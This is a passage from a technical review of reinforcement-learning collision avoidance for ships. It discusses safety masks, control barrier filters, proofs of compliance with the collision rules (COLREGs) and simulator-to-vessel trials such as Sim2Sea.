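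Training on the failures can also shift the policy's weakness to other encounters. In Müller and colleagues' method, 16 new scenarios enter the pool each round, so a scenario disappears after 64 rounds. If the policy later loses the ability to handle it, only a new search would reveal the loss. Their second test included scenarios from throughout training, which gives some protection against missing such losses, but they did not run a new search against the finished policies. That search should use a different method from the one in training, since a policy may have learned to handle the manoeuvres that one method tends to produce. If it found failures as quickly as before, training would have changed where the policy fails without making failures harder to find.

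Test scenarios must also stay separate from training scenarios. Splitting them at random is not enough, because two scenarios from the same search may differ by only a few degrees, and training on one can prepare the policy for the other. Sun and colleagues guard against a similar problem in their track generator by assigning all of a ship's tracks to either training or testing. For a navigation policy, a developer could reserve whole traffic situations, together with every failure a search derives from them, until training is over. Once the developer changes the policy in response to those failures, they become training data and the next version needs a new test set.

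## Proofs of rule compliance and filters that overrule the policy

Training on failures makes dangerous commands rarer, but the policy can still issue one. To rule them out, a developer has to limit what the policy may do while it steers the ship. Researchers use "safe" for several kinds of protection that differ greatly in strength.

A penalty or constraint during training lowers the average risk, but it does not block individual unsafe commands. Masks and filters do this while the ship is under way. A mask removes unsafe commands before the policy chooses, and a filter changes the chosen command if it is unsafe. Both depend on a model of how the ships move, so they miss any danger the model leaves out. A proof shows that every command they permit complies with a stated rule, provided that the ships behave as the model assumes.

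### Constraints during training

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the algorithm a limit as well as a reward:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is an expected cost, such as collisions per voyage, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. A common method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises that multiple while the expected cost exceeds the limit. The designer doesn't have to guess how large a collision penalty must be to keep the policy from risking collisions for more reward. But the limit applies to an average, so with $d$ at 0.01, a policy could cause 100 collisions in 10,000 voyages and still satisfy the constraint, even if they all happened in the same kind of crossing.

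In *COLERGs-constrained safe reinforcement learning for realising MASS's risk-informed collision avoidance decision making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied a looser version of this idea to encounters with several ships. (MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ships.) They put collision risk into both the reward and the critic. They also treated two ships with overlapping risk areas as one obstacle, so that the policy goes round both instead of avoiding one and meeting the other. In a simulation with three ships and eight fixed obstacles, this shortened the avoidance from 88 steps to 76. In a harbour, treating two ships as one could also rule out a gap between them that a pilot would use.

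The policy avoided collisions in 91.3% of cases during training. That figure includes exploration, so the finished policy may do better, but the study gives no collision rate from a separate test. The study also reports that search efficiency, which measures learning speed, was 12% better than with constrained policy optimisation, an established algorithm for problems with constraints.

Better evidence on soft penalties comes from *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, the 2024 study whose formal rules Müller and colleagues adapted. Krasowski and Althoff trained ten policies with a reward term for the COLREGs and ten without one. The term brought small reductions in collisions, from 3.13% to 2.85% of test voyages, and in rule violations, from 2.65 to 2.24 per voyage.

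### The velocity obstacle and the headings it removes

A mask can use the velocity obstacle to recognise dangerous commands quickly. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes the geometry for a conventional planner, but the same geometry works equally well as a mask for a learned policy. The paper treats own ship as a point and the target as a disc of radius $R$, which includes own ship's radius and a safety margin.

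With $\mathbf{p}$ again the target's position relative to own ship, write $\mathbf{v}$ for own ship's velocity and $\mathbf{u}$ for the target's. Seen from the target, own ship moves along $\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{u}$. She enters the disc if that line passes within $R$ of its centre, which happens when the angle between $\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ is small enough:

$$VO = \left\{\mathbf{v} : \angle(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{u},\, \mathbf{p}) < \arcsin\frac{R}{|\mathbf{p}|}\right\}.$$

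In the worked crossing, the target is 1,166 m away on a bearing of 31 degrees. With $R$ at 300 m, the disc covers 15 degrees on either side of that bearing. At 10 knots, own ship enters it on any heading between 19 degrees to port and 21 degrees to starboard of her present course. If the policy chose among headings 10 degrees apart, the mask would remove 10 degrees to port, straight ahead, and 10 and 20 degrees to starboard. (The policy that Cui and colleagues put on a real boat also has a mask.)

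That still allows turns in either direction, so Patil and colleagues add the collision rules by keeping only the velocities on the side of the velocity obstacle that the encounter requires. In this crossing, own ship must turn at least 21 degrees to starboard.

They also enlarge the obstacle for errors in the target's estimated position and velocity. The table applies their construction to the worked crossing.

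| Allowance for error | Headings removed at 10 knots |
|---|---|
| None | 19° to port to 21° to starboard |
| 50 m in position | 22° to port to 25° to starboard |
| 50 m in position and 1 knot in velocity | 30° to port to 31° to starboard |

Modest errors widen the blocked arc from 40 degrees to 61, so better sensors would give a masked policy more room to manoeuvre.

The geometry assumes that own ship can change velocity instantly. Waltz and Okhrin's tanker would need 84 seconds to turn 21 degrees, and the blocked arc widens as the ships approach. Patil and colleagues make the commands realistic by limiting how far the velocity can change in each step. However, the ship's actual velocity may stay inside the velocity obstacle while it turns.

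Their planner also covers shallow water with circles and treats each circle as a stationary ship. An optimisation program chooses as few circles as possible to cover the whole shoal while taking up little navigable water, though in a narrow channel even a small overlap with that water may matter. A harbour version also needs a time horizon, because the basic velocity obstacle has no time limit and, near a bend, would rule out a good heading that reaches the bank only after two kilometres.

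### When no permitted action remains

Suppose the earlier two-ship example also includes a vessel 300 m to starboard on a parallel course. With the same 300 m margin, that vessel's velocity obstacle rules out every starboard turn at 10 knots. The crossing target's velocity obstacle already rules out the present course and port turns of up to 19 degrees, so only larger port turns remain. If the mask also requires a starboard turn for the crossing target, no course is left at this speed.

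Slowing down just passes the test, because the parallel vessel then passes at exactly 300 m. A margin of 310 m would rule out that option too. Such a small change in one setting can leave the policy with no permitted action, so the designer has to plan for that case.

Patil and colleagues command a stop in that case and call this the optimal action, but a ship takes time to stop. Suppose that, one minute before the collision, own ship in the worked crossing starts braking at 0.048 m/s², the limit Krasowski and Althoff set for normal operation. When the target arrives, own ship is still moving and is only 86 m short of the meeting point. If it is 175 m long, like their container ship, its bow is already in the target's path.

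A stopped ship is also hard to control. Its rudder needs water flowing past it, and a current of one knot carries the ship 31 m a minute. In a channel it may drift onto a bank or across the fairway while the ships behind it, with little room to pass, have to stop as well. Under Rule 9, vessels must avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if circumstances allow. Stopping early in a wide basin may be sensible, but a filter that runs out of options is likely to do so late and in a confined place.

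### Filters that plan an escape

A predictive safety filter tries to avoid running out of options by approving a command only if a complete escape plan follows from it. At each step it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\; u_k\in\mathcal{U},\; x_k\in\mathcal{X}_k,\; x_N\in\mathcal{S}.$$

The function $f$ predicts own ship's motion, $\mathcal{U}$ contains the commands the ship can carry out, and $\mathcal{X}_k$ contains the states clear of banks and predicted traffic at step $k$. The plan must end in $\mathcal{S}$, a set of states from which a known backup manoeuvre keeps the ship safe indefinitely. The filter sends only the first command, which is as close as possible to the policy's command, and plans again at the next step. If it then finds no new plan, the ship follows the rest of the previous one.

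The guarantee requires an accurate ship model, traffic that stays within the predictions, and a suitable set $\mathcal{S}$. A road vehicle can often end its plan by braking to a halt, but Krasowski and Althoff point out that the COLREGs do not define any state in which a ship is permanently safe. In a harbour, $\mathcal{S}$ might contain a free berth or an anchorage with room to swing. If the nearest one is ten minutes away at 10 knots, the filter has to plan more than 3 km ahead through traffic whose movements it can predict only roughly.

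### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the long plan with a single inequality for the present command. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For two vessels a distance $d$ apart with a safety radius $r$, Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, use

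$$h = d^2 - r^2, \qquad \dot h \ge -\alpha(h).$$

(USV stands for uncrewed surface vehicle.) The function $\alpha$ limits how fast $h$ may fall. The limit tightens as the vessels approach each other and reaches zero at the boundary, so a vessel that always satisfies the inequality cannot enter the safety radius.

The rate of change of $h$ also depends on the other vessel, whose next command is unknown. Paine and colleagues assume the worst command that vessel could give and choose a command for own vessel that satisfies the inequality even in that case. Each additional neighbour adds an inequality. The filter then picks the command that satisfies every inequality and is closest to the one the navigation program proposed.

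Their settings use $\alpha(h) = h$ and a radius of 15 m. Suppose own boat heads straight for another whose top speed is 2 m/s. Ignoring rotation, her permitted approach speed in metres per second is

$$\frac{d^2 - 15^2}{2d} - 2.$$

At 30 m this gives a limit of more than 9 m/s, so the filter does nothing. At 19.5 m the filter begins to slow a boat travelling at 2 m/s, and at 17.1 m it stops the boat from approaching. At 15 m the boat has to back away at 2 m/s, which is as fast as the other boat can come towards it.

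Paine and colleagues assume that the controlled vessel can move at least as fast as its neighbour in any direction, which would be the hardest of their assumptions to meet in a port. They also assume that the vessel has every neighbour's position, heading, and limits of speed and rate of turn. Their model has no inertia. These assumptions may be tolerable for small boats at walking pace, but a loaded tanker cannot reverse fast enough to stay clear of an approaching ferry.

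### The filter with and without the rules

Paine and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated "joust", in which boats start around a 64 m circle at 1 to 2 m/s and all cross to the opposite side at once. They compared the filter, a hand-written program based on the collision rules, and the two together, running each through 100,000 encounters. They counted a near miss when two boats came within 10 m and a collision when they came within 3 m.

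| | Near misses | Collisions | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Filter alone | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Rules and filter | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

Combining the rules with the filter clearly works best. The rules settle most encounters early, often by slowing one boat until another has passed, so the filter intervenes less. The filter alone treats every side of a neighbouring boat alike, so two boats can dodge repeatedly before they get past each other, which contributes to the extra distance they travel.

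The near misses also show that the mathematical guarantee did not hold in the simulation. The filter should have kept the boats about 15 m apart, yet they came within 10 m in 174 encounters. When no command satisfies all the inequalities, the filter relaxes them just enough that one does. Paine and colleagues explain that this can happen when boats start too close together, block each other, or drift in ways that the model omits. The absence of collisions is therefore a strong experimental result, but the proof does not guarantee it.

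They then ran the joust on the water with three different uncrewed vessels, the largest 16 feet (4.9 m) long, and a small crewed boat whose operator deliberately drove as straight as possible, sometimes breaking the rules. Only the uncrewed vessels had the filter. The four vessels completed several rounds over about an hour without a collision, although the largest made several sharp turns in one round with the filter alone. The trial shows that the same filter can work on different hulls and around a human operator who is reluctant to turn. However, an hour of low-speed driving with one crewed boat provides little evidence about rare failures, and they did not run a comparison with the rules alone.

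None of the vessels in these tests ran a learned policy. Paine and colleagues mention that they also used the filter in trials with learned behaviour, where human supervisors felt less stress, but they give no failure rates from those trials.

### A mask that enforces the collision rules

The filter in the joust enforces a minimum distance and would accept a turn to port if that were the smallest correction. Krasowski and Althoff instead set out to prove compliance with the COLREGs. They wrote the rules in temporal logic, which falsification also uses to score near misses, and ranked them. An emergency rule comes first, then the duties to give way when crossing, meeting head-on or overtaking, and finally the duty to stand on.

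A state machine keeps track of which rule applies. It has one state for open water, one for standing on, one for each kind of give-way encounter and one for emergencies. Krasowski and Althoff prove that no two encounter types can apply to the same pair of ships at once and that the machine follows the rules in the right order. In each state, the policy may choose only from a verified set of actions:

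- In open water, all normal combinations of seven accelerations and seven rates of turn are available.
- When own ship must stand on, the only action is to hold course and speed.
- When she must give way, a search program builds manoeuvres from 40-second segments, up to 200 seconds long. Each must start with a turn of at least 20 degrees in the required direction and end off the collision course without an overlap on the way. The policy chooses among those that pass.
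- In an emergency, a conventional controller takes over. It usually steers behind the other ship's stern, but turns 90 degrees if that ship is nearly ahead and coming the other way.

To detect an emergency, the program calculates everywhere the other ship could be during the next 180 seconds. If any of those positions overlaps own ship's track at its present course and speed, the emergency controller takes over. This lets the controller handle a give-way vessel that fails to act.

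Krasowski and Althoff acknowledge two gaps in their proof. It shows that the permitted actions comply with the rules, but not that a compliant action always exists, so they tuned the time limits by hand. They also could not verify that the emergency manoeuvre minimises risk, because the COLREGs don't define what that means. They observed no collisions in tests, but did not prove that none can occur.

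They trained the masked policies with PPO and tested ten policies of each type on 600 artificial encounters. They also added the mask to policies trained without it.

| Policy | Mask | Goal reached | Collisions | Rule violations per voyage | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for rules | None | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Reward for rules | None | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
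| No reward for rules | Added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Reward for rules | Added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Reward for rules | In training and testing | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |

Without a mask, the policies collided in nearly 190 of 6,000 runs (about 3%), against none with any of the masks, which is a convincing difference. Policies trained with the mask complete only slightly fewer voyages, but adding it after training roughly halves the success rate. Krasowski and Althoff think the added mask leads those policies into situations that were rare in their training.

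They also used 49 encounters from a month of recorded traffic off the American coast. The unmasked policies collided in two of 490 runs (0.41%), too few for the comparison with zero to show much about the benefit of the mask. Adding the mask after training lowered the success rate by only a few percentage points. Most recorded encounters were evidently easier than the artificial ones, and the mask intervened less.

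### Assumptions that a harbour breaks

The proof depends on five stated assumptions, and an ordinary port breaks all of them at times.

| Assumption | What happens in a harbour |
|---|---|
| Open sea without signs, traffic lanes or fixed obstacles | Banks, quays and buoys limit every turn, and Rules 9 and 10 and local rules add duties |
| One other vessel, and both power-driven | Several vessels meet at once, some under sail or towing |
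| Own ship moves exactly as the model predicts | Wind, current and nearby banks push her off the predicted track |
| Observation of the other ship has no errors | AIS reports arrive late or not at all, and radar misses small craft |
| No collision-avoidance rule applies at the start | A ship may leave her berth straight into an encounter |

More engineering could ease some of these problems. A mask could include banks and allow for measurement error, as Patil and colleagues' planner does for shallow water. *Integrating rule awareness and semantic reasoning in collision-free vessel path planning* (Kougiatsos, Dhyani and Reppa, 2026) addresses local rules with a planner that switches between the COLREGs and Dutch inland rules based on the vessel's position, and also treats the banks as obstacles. The paper demonstrates the planner in simulated head-on and crossing encounters between a coastal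 area and an inland waterway.

The limit to one other vessel is harder to remove because duties to several vessels can conflict. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that nobody can prove compliance in such traffic until regulators define it. A developer could still prove that the ship keeps a minimum distance from every other vessel, which is a weaker claim but more useful in a crowded port.

The proof also depends on limits on the other ship's speed and acceleration, which Krasowski and Althoff set at 10 m/s and 0.045 m/s². Their own container ship could exceed the acceleration limit, since at 5 m/s and its fastest normal rate of turn it accelerates sideways at 0.09 m/s². A fast ferry or pilot boat would easily exceed that limit, and the emergency prediction would then miss some of the places it could reach.

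The program would already declare too many emergencies in a port, and raising the limits would make it declare more. Two ships approaching each other, each at 10 knots, close one nautical mile in 180 seconds. Under the present limits, the other ship could move more than 700 m sideways in that time. The program would therefore declare an emergency for an oncoming ship a mile away, even if that ship were keeping to its own side of the fairway. The emergency controller would then turn own ship 90 degrees, towards a bank or across the channel. The worked crossing would also start as an emergency, so the policy would never choose a give-way manoeuvre.

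### Blocked traffic and what is left to learn

A filter that assumes worst-case behaviour from every other vessel is safest where there is plenty of room. In a busy fairway it will often classify ordinary traffic as dangerous, because safe passing there depends on crews doing what others expect. If two ships carry such a filter, each may wait for the other.

The obvious compromise is to assume that the other ship will behave normally as long as it has done so, and to prepare for the worst only at close range. Krasowski and Althoff's search for give-way manoeuvres already assumes that the other ship holds its course and speed. A port version could assume that oncoming ships stay in their lanes, and tighten its limits when one starts to drift out. The guarantee would then depend on recognising the drift in time. That risk seems reasonable in a channel where every passing ship would otherwise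 count as an emergency, but a developer would have to disclose it and measure how often the system recognises drift too late.

A mask leaves the policy fewer decisions to make. In Krasowski and Althoff's system, the policy has no choice when own ship stands on or an emergency arises, and in their examples the search for a give-way manoeuvre starts from only two possible turns. Learning still helped considerably in the artificial encounters, where policies that trained with the mask reached the goal nearly twice as often as those that received it later. They also spent 6% of their time under emergency control instead of 10%, which matters for safety because the emergency controller is the part of the system without a proof.

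These results show that a policy should train with the mask it will use, but they do not show that the ship needs a learned policy, because Krasowski and Althoff did not test a simple program with the same mask, such as one that always picks the permitted action closest to the direct course. Patil and colleagues' planner works much like this without learning, and Paine and colleagues got their best results with hand-written rules. If a simple program reached the goal as often as the learned policy and caused no more emergencies, a port would have good reason to prefer it, because an assessor could read its code.

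The case for learning is stronger in traffic with several ships, where the rules don't fully specify what each ship should do and a policy can take many movements into account at once. A filter could still enforce a minimum distance there, but the policy would determine which ship goes first and how much warning the others get.

A policy that has always trained with a mask may also depend on it. Its training never included the results of the commands the mask removes, so it may not have learned to avoid them. Krasowski and Althoff did not test their masked policies with the mask switched off, so their results don't show how a ship steered by one of these policies would behave if the mask's software failed.

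## Trials on real water and the gap between simulator and ship

A safety filter checks each command against a model of the ship, and the policy learned to steer in a similar model. If the real ship turns more slowly than both models predict, the policy may start a turn too late and the filter may approve the command. Trials on the water can expose such errors, but researchers have published few such trials, and most involve small boats.

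### How a ship differs from her simulated copy

Inertia is the easiest part to simulate. The widely used MMG model (named after the Maneuvering Modeling Group) adds up the forces from the hull, propeller and rudder and applies them to the ship's mass, plus an allowance for the water that moves with it.

Engines and rudders also take time to respond. In *Robust Path Following on Rivers Using Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Paulig and Okhrin (2023) limited the rudder to 2 degrees a second, so moving it from 20 degrees on one side to 20 degrees on the other takes 20 seconds. In *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID*, Sheltraw, Lazouski and colleagues (2026) estimated that their small electric boat gets only about half as much thrust in reverse as it does ahead from the same command. A simulator with equal thrust in both directions would therefore greatly underestimate the boat's stopping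 distance.

A uniform current moves two ships under way equally, so it leaves their DCPA unchanged, but it can carry both towards a pier or a moored ship. At a harbour entrance, the current may run across the opening while the water inside is nearly still. As a ship enters, its bow leaves the current before its stern does, and the ship swings.

When a ship sails close to a bank, the water speeds up in the gap and its pressure falls, which usually draws the stern towards the bank and turns the bow away. A passing ship causes similar forces, which change direction as it passes. The equations of motion that Paulig and Okhrin use have no term for either effect, nor do those in Sim2Sea, which Cui and colleagues tested on a 17-ton vessel, so neither policy encountered the pull towards a bank in training with these equations. Slowing down weakens the pull, but neither policy changes the ship's speed.

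### Depth and flow on the Rhine and the Elbe

Paulig and Okhrin developed a rudder controller for a simulated vessel 64 m long, about the size of a small or medium inland cargo ship. They trained the controller on randomly generated rivers 500 m wide, with currents of up to 1.5 m/s, then tested it in simulation with real depth and current data from the Rhine.

The vessel turned noticeably worse when the water was only 1.2 times as deep as her draught, which left about 0.8 m under the keel. Training episodes ended with a penalty if the water became any shallower, because the formulas for shallow water are unrealistic below that depth. The controller therefore learned to avoid such water but not to steer in it. Its simulated results cannot be used to judge how well it would steer in a port where ships sail with less water under the keel.

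Current changes how far a vessel travels over the ground while the controller reacts. The middle Rhine flows at up to 2.4 m/s. In that current, a vessel moving at 4 m/s through the water covers 16 m in ten seconds when heading upstream and 64 m when heading downstream. The learned controller coped with both directions, although it had been trained in slower currents.

Paulig and Okhrin compared the learned controller with a conventional PID controller, which sets the rudder from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. On a sharp bend near Düsseldorf harbour, the learned controller strayed at most 4.4 m from the planned path, against 26.3 m for the PID controller. Near the Lorelei, a narrow and winding stretch, the maximum deviations were 14.7 m and 27.5 m. The comparison probably overstates the learned controller's advantage, because the tuning program had set the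 PID controller's weight on accumulated error to zero, and that term normally corrects for a steady disturbance such as current. Paulig and Okhrin attribute the PID controller's trouble against strong currents to unsuitable settings.

The PID controller did better than the learned controller in a straight canal. When started 50 m off the path, the learned controller had difficulty returning, which Paulig and Okhrin attribute to the rarity of such large errors in training. Its rudder also jittered. A penalty for rapid rudder changes had reduced the jitter but made the controller less accurate, so they removed the penalty. With noisy sensors, the learned controller stayed more accurate than the PID controller, but the noise changed its track more than the PID controller's.

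*2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* (Waltz, Paulig and Okhrin, 2023) simulates traffic on the lower Elbe using ships that follow recorded AIS tracks, along with wind, waves and current. One policy plans a short path every 30 seconds when other ships are near, and another steers along it with a new rudder command every 5 seconds. The planner has to follow a German rule that ships overtake on the port side of the slower vessel. Its average minimum distance from other vessels was 65% larger than a conventional planner's, and the steering policy's average error was 61% of a PID controller's.

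Each plan assumes that the other ships hold course and speed. Two ships meeting head-on at 10 knots each close about 309 m in 30 seconds, so a ship that turns just after one plan is made could invalidate it well before the next. A harbour version would probably have to plan more often. All of these river and estuary results come from simulation, so they show which forces a harbour simulator should include, but not how a policy trained with those forces performs on a real ship.

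### How Sim2Sea trains its policy

Cui and colleagues presented Sim2Sea in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. Their simulator includes the MMG equations and two simpler motion models. In a speed test on one graphics processor, it calculated 50 commands for each of 65,536 vessels in 0.028 seconds. If each command lasts one second, that is 38 days of sailing in total. The 0.028 seconds covers only the vessels' motion, so training the policy takes much longer.

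The simulator also checks for collisions along the whole path between steps. When two boats approach each other at 10 knots each, the gap between them shrinks by about 10 m every second, so a program that compared their positions only once a second could miss a collision between small hulls.

The policy receives information about its surroundings in two forms. The first is a short list of numbers that combines the danger from all nearby obstacles, so its length stays the same however many there are. If the program adds these dangers as vectors, equal threats to port and starboard can cancel out. The second form is an overhead image drawn from the chart, AIS and radar, which still shows both obstacles. A transformer, a network that processes sequences, takes the list from each of the last several steps, so the policy can detect drift and the delayed effect of its earlier commands.

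At each step the policy chooses one of eighteen headings, about 20 degrees apart, after a mask has removed those that would lead to a collision within a short horizon (five control steps in an example from Cui and colleagues). A conventional controller then adjusts the throttle and steering to follow the chosen heading.

Cui and colleagues also use domain randomisation, so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact version of the physics. They slightly disturb the observations and commands, but concentrate on the current:

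$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{current}} = A\, f(t)\, \mathbf{d}_{\text{main}} + \epsilon\, \mathbf{d}_{\text{random}}(t).$$

Each episode has its own main direction $\mathbf{d}_{\text{main}}$ and peak speed $A$. The factor $f(t)$ varies between 0.8 and 1, and the last term adds a small disturbance. With $A$ at 1 m/s, a current from the side would push a boat travelling at 10 knots up to 11 degrees off its heading. The policy has to learn to correct for an angle that differs between episodes.

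The formula varies the current over time but not from place to place, which is reasonable for a few minutes in open coastal water. It omits the cross-stream at a harbour entrance, so a policy that has learned to infer one steady current could correct in the wrong direction when the boat passes behind a breakwater.

### Simulated voyages along a coast and into a port

Cui and colleagues trained and tested the policy on two maps, each 2 km square. One has a coastline with fish-farming areas, and the other requires the vessel to enter a port through a gap in a breakwater. Each map contains three fixed obstacles and three moving ones, which follow set routes at constant speed and do not react.

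| Method | Success, coast | Success, port | Average steps, coast | Average steps, port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% | 500 | 343 |
| Learning with the COLREGs in the reward | 83% | 77% | 587 | 467 |
| Learning with velocity obstacles in the reward | 77% | 47% | 558 | 356 |
| Velocity obstacles without learning | 70% | 67% | 488 | 314 |

Sim2Sea had the highest success rate on both maps, but the rates come from few test voyages. Cui and colleagues describe ten test runs per map and three training runs for each learned method, and all the percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 30. If each rate comes from 30 voyages, Sim2Sea beat the policy with a rule-based reward by three successes on the coast and four in the port, and chance could easily produce either gap. In the port, its lead over the policy with velocity obstacles in the reward is much clearer, at 27 successes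 to 14.

The results don't separate collisions from voyages that ran out of time, so the 10% failure rate in the port could represent three collisions, three slow voyages or a mix of the two. Cui and colleagues also report no score for compliance with the collision rules. Sim2Sea's reward has no term for those rules, and its mask would allow a turn to port in a head-on meeting. The policy with a rule-based reward took longer to arrive, perhaps because it made the larger detours that the rules often require. A port could reasonably prefer that policy if the longer voyages made its manoeuvres predictable, but the study provides no way to check whether they did.

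### The trial on a 17-ton vessel

The trial vessel has twin water jets and a top speed of 32 knots, but the policy ran it at a fixed 10 knots and chose a new heading once a second. A qualified operator stayed in the cabin and could take over at any moment.

The trial tested the policy in open water, where the port, coastline and fixed obstacles were all virtual. The policy received data on real vessels nearby through AIS. This was a sensible way to protect the boat, which could run over a virtual breakwater without damage. But a virtual bank does not pull at the stern or make the water shallower, and a virtual breakwater does not hide boats from radar. The trial therefore tested the policy against real inertia, delay and open-water current, but not against the forces that a harbour adds.

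The full version reached its goals smoothly and without a collision on both layouts. A version trained without domain randomisation steered rapidly from side to side, which Cui and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the simulator's ideal conditions. In traffic, such steering would go against Rule 8, because other crews could not tell where the vessel was going.

A version without memory did much worse, manoeuvring erratically and colliding with obstacles that were presumably virtual. It had the same mask, but the mask can approve a heading that the real boat cannot reach in time. A simple mask may therefore not prevent collisions when the policy controls the vessel badly.

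Cui and colleagues don't state how many runs they made, how many real vessels came near, or how close they passed. They plot one track for each version on each layout. The two reduced versions failed clearly enough to suggest that randomisation and memory both matter, but the full version's success isn't enough to estimate its collision rate. The trial also doesn't show how the policy would deal with a small boat that carries no AIS.

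### A mask with a range of 26 metres

If Sim2Sea's mask used the five-step example setting in the trial, where each control step lasted one second, it checked five seconds ahead. At 10 knots, a vessel covers about 26 m in that time. With an oncoming boat at the same speed, the mask would begin to remove headings when the two were about 51 m from touching. In the simulated tests, it classed an average of about one heading in eighteen as unsafe.

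A light boat with water jets may be able to turn away within that distance, but a large ship could not. At the braking limit Krasowski and Althoff set for normal operation, a ship moving at 10 knots needs 107 seconds and about 275 m to stop, more than ten times the mask's reach. Waltz and Okhrin's tanker would turn by little more than one degree in five seconds, so by the time such a mask removed a heading, the tanker could no longer avoid the collision.

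Extending the horizon to 107 seconds would make the mask check about 550 m in a straight line along each heading, which is too far near a bend. A large ship needs a mask that checks the curved paths it can sail. Sim2Sea's published procedure also does not cover a step where all eighteen headings are unsafe, in which case the formula for choosing among the permitted headings divides zero by zero.

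### Fitting the simulator to one boat

Developers can also narrow the gap by measuring the boat and adjusting the simulator to match. Sheltraw and colleagues did this with the BlueBoat, an uncrewed craft about 1 m long. They first estimated drag and propeller thrust from its computer-drawn design and a few short runs on open water. A search program then replayed the recorded motor commands in the simulator and changed the estimates by up to 30% until the simulated boat moved like the real one.

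The researchers trained policies with four versions of the simulator and tested them on a river in calm weather. Each policy had to follow a path in three runs and hold the boat in place in four. The table gives the average errors.

| Simulator settings | Distance off the path | Distance from the holding point | Heading error when holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 0.42 m | 1.07 m | 17.3° |
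| Fitted to four kinds of run | 0.42 m | 0.39 m | 10.4° |
| Fitted to one zigzag run | 2.91 m | 0.57 m | 12.7° |
| Fitted to four, with altered randomisation | 0.55 m | 0.64 m | 10.7° |

Fitting the simulator to four kinds of run cut the position error when holding station by 64%, but hardly changed path following. The policy trained in the simulator fitted to a single zigzag run missed a turn and left the path. In that simulator, resistance to turning was about 30% higher than the direct estimate, while the fit to four kinds of run put it about 30% lower. Both values are at the limits of the search range, so the true value remains uncertain.

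The policy that missed the turn had scored about as well in training as the others, which is the most important detail for safety. Its good score in simulation was no warning of the failure, because the policy had learned to steer a simulated boat that behaved differently from the real one.

The last version was trained with some simulator settings varied by up to 30%, instead of the usual 10%, and did worse on all three measures. This is consistent with the result of Cui and colleagues, whose boat oscillated when its policy was trained without randomisation. Variation can protect a policy against small errors, but too much makes the policy suit boats quite unlike the real one. The test also reduced the variation in one propeller setting to under 3%, so we can't tell from it what a uniform increase would do. With three or four runs per policy, the smaller differences in the table may be due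 to chance.

### Trials on larger ships and in ports

Most other trials involve small craft. Waltz and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment in which a learned policy steered a small vessel along a straight path. Cui and colleagues list work on a small surface vessel, a spherical robot in a tank and a wind-powered boat in a basin. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) is about a boat that collects floating waste, so the policy has to reach objects rather than avoid them.

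The closest precedent to Sim2Sea on a larger vessel was a trial in Osaka Bay on 9 December 2020. In a press release, the Japanese shipping group NYK (2020) describes a system that learned to avoid collisions through a vast number of simulated voyages. The system uses radar and AIS to choose a course, which it sends to the autopilot. Experienced operators evaluated it in a ship-handling simulator before it was connected to the Fukae Maru, Kobe University's training ship.

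NYK reports that the trial "confirmed and evaluated" avoidance of other ships and obstacles, but the release does not give passing distances or the number of encounters or manual takeovers. Cui and colleagues describe their Sim2Sea trial as the first success of its kind, to their knowledge, on a vessel of its size. That claim depends on whether the Osaka Bay trial counts as the same kind. Sim2Sea still provides the better evidence because it explains how the policy works and shows how two reduced versions failed.

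A related test in Tokyo Bay is weaker evidence about learned steering because the software only suggested routes, which is much easier than steering the ship. According to Offshore Energy's *MOL moves forward with research on autonomous collision avoidance*, software from the shipping company MOL calculated zones where a collision could occur and suggested routes around them in real time on board the training ship Shioji Maru.

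There appears to be no published trial of a learned collision-avoidance policy in a working harbour, though a company may have run one without publishing it. The evidence from real vessels currently comes from open or sheltered water.

Work on conventional automation shows how cautious a first port trial would have to be. In *Automatic, cooperative maneuvering of watercraft within ports*, Marx and colleagues (2026) planned an encounter between three vessels in a naval port near Rostock that is closed to public traffic. The officers of the largest vessel, the DENEB, which is about 50 m long, required 50 m of clear water on the starboard bow, 25 m at the sides and stern, and wind of no more than 8 m/s. Each vessel needed a dedicated skipper. The automatic manoeuvre would end if a vessel was 5 degrees off its planned course, 10 m off its track or 1 m/s off its planned speed.

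Paulig and Okhrin's simulated controller would have stayed within the 10 m limit on the Düsseldorf bend but exceeded it near the Lorelei. Sim2Sea would need a different test, because it chooses a new heading every second and has no planned track to compare with the actual one. Waltz and colleagues' two-part design would fit such limits better, since its planner produces a path that a skipper can see in advance.

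### Learning on a working vessel

Cui et al. and Sheltraw et al. fixed their policies before the trials. There appears to be no published study of a policy that kept learning on board among other people's ships. Learning on real voyages would expose a policy to the currents, delays and human habits that simulators miss, but the learning algorithm would need to explore by trying actions whose results are uncertain.

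Useful exploration is dangerous on a large ship because the algorithm has to hold a trial turn for a minute or more to learn where it leads. A random rudder angle held for three seconds barely moves a tanker, so the algorithm learns almost nothing from it. Nearby crews would see the longer turn as a real manoeuvre and respond to it. If the ship were the stand-on vessel, the turn could also break Rule 17, which requires that vessel to keep its course and speed.

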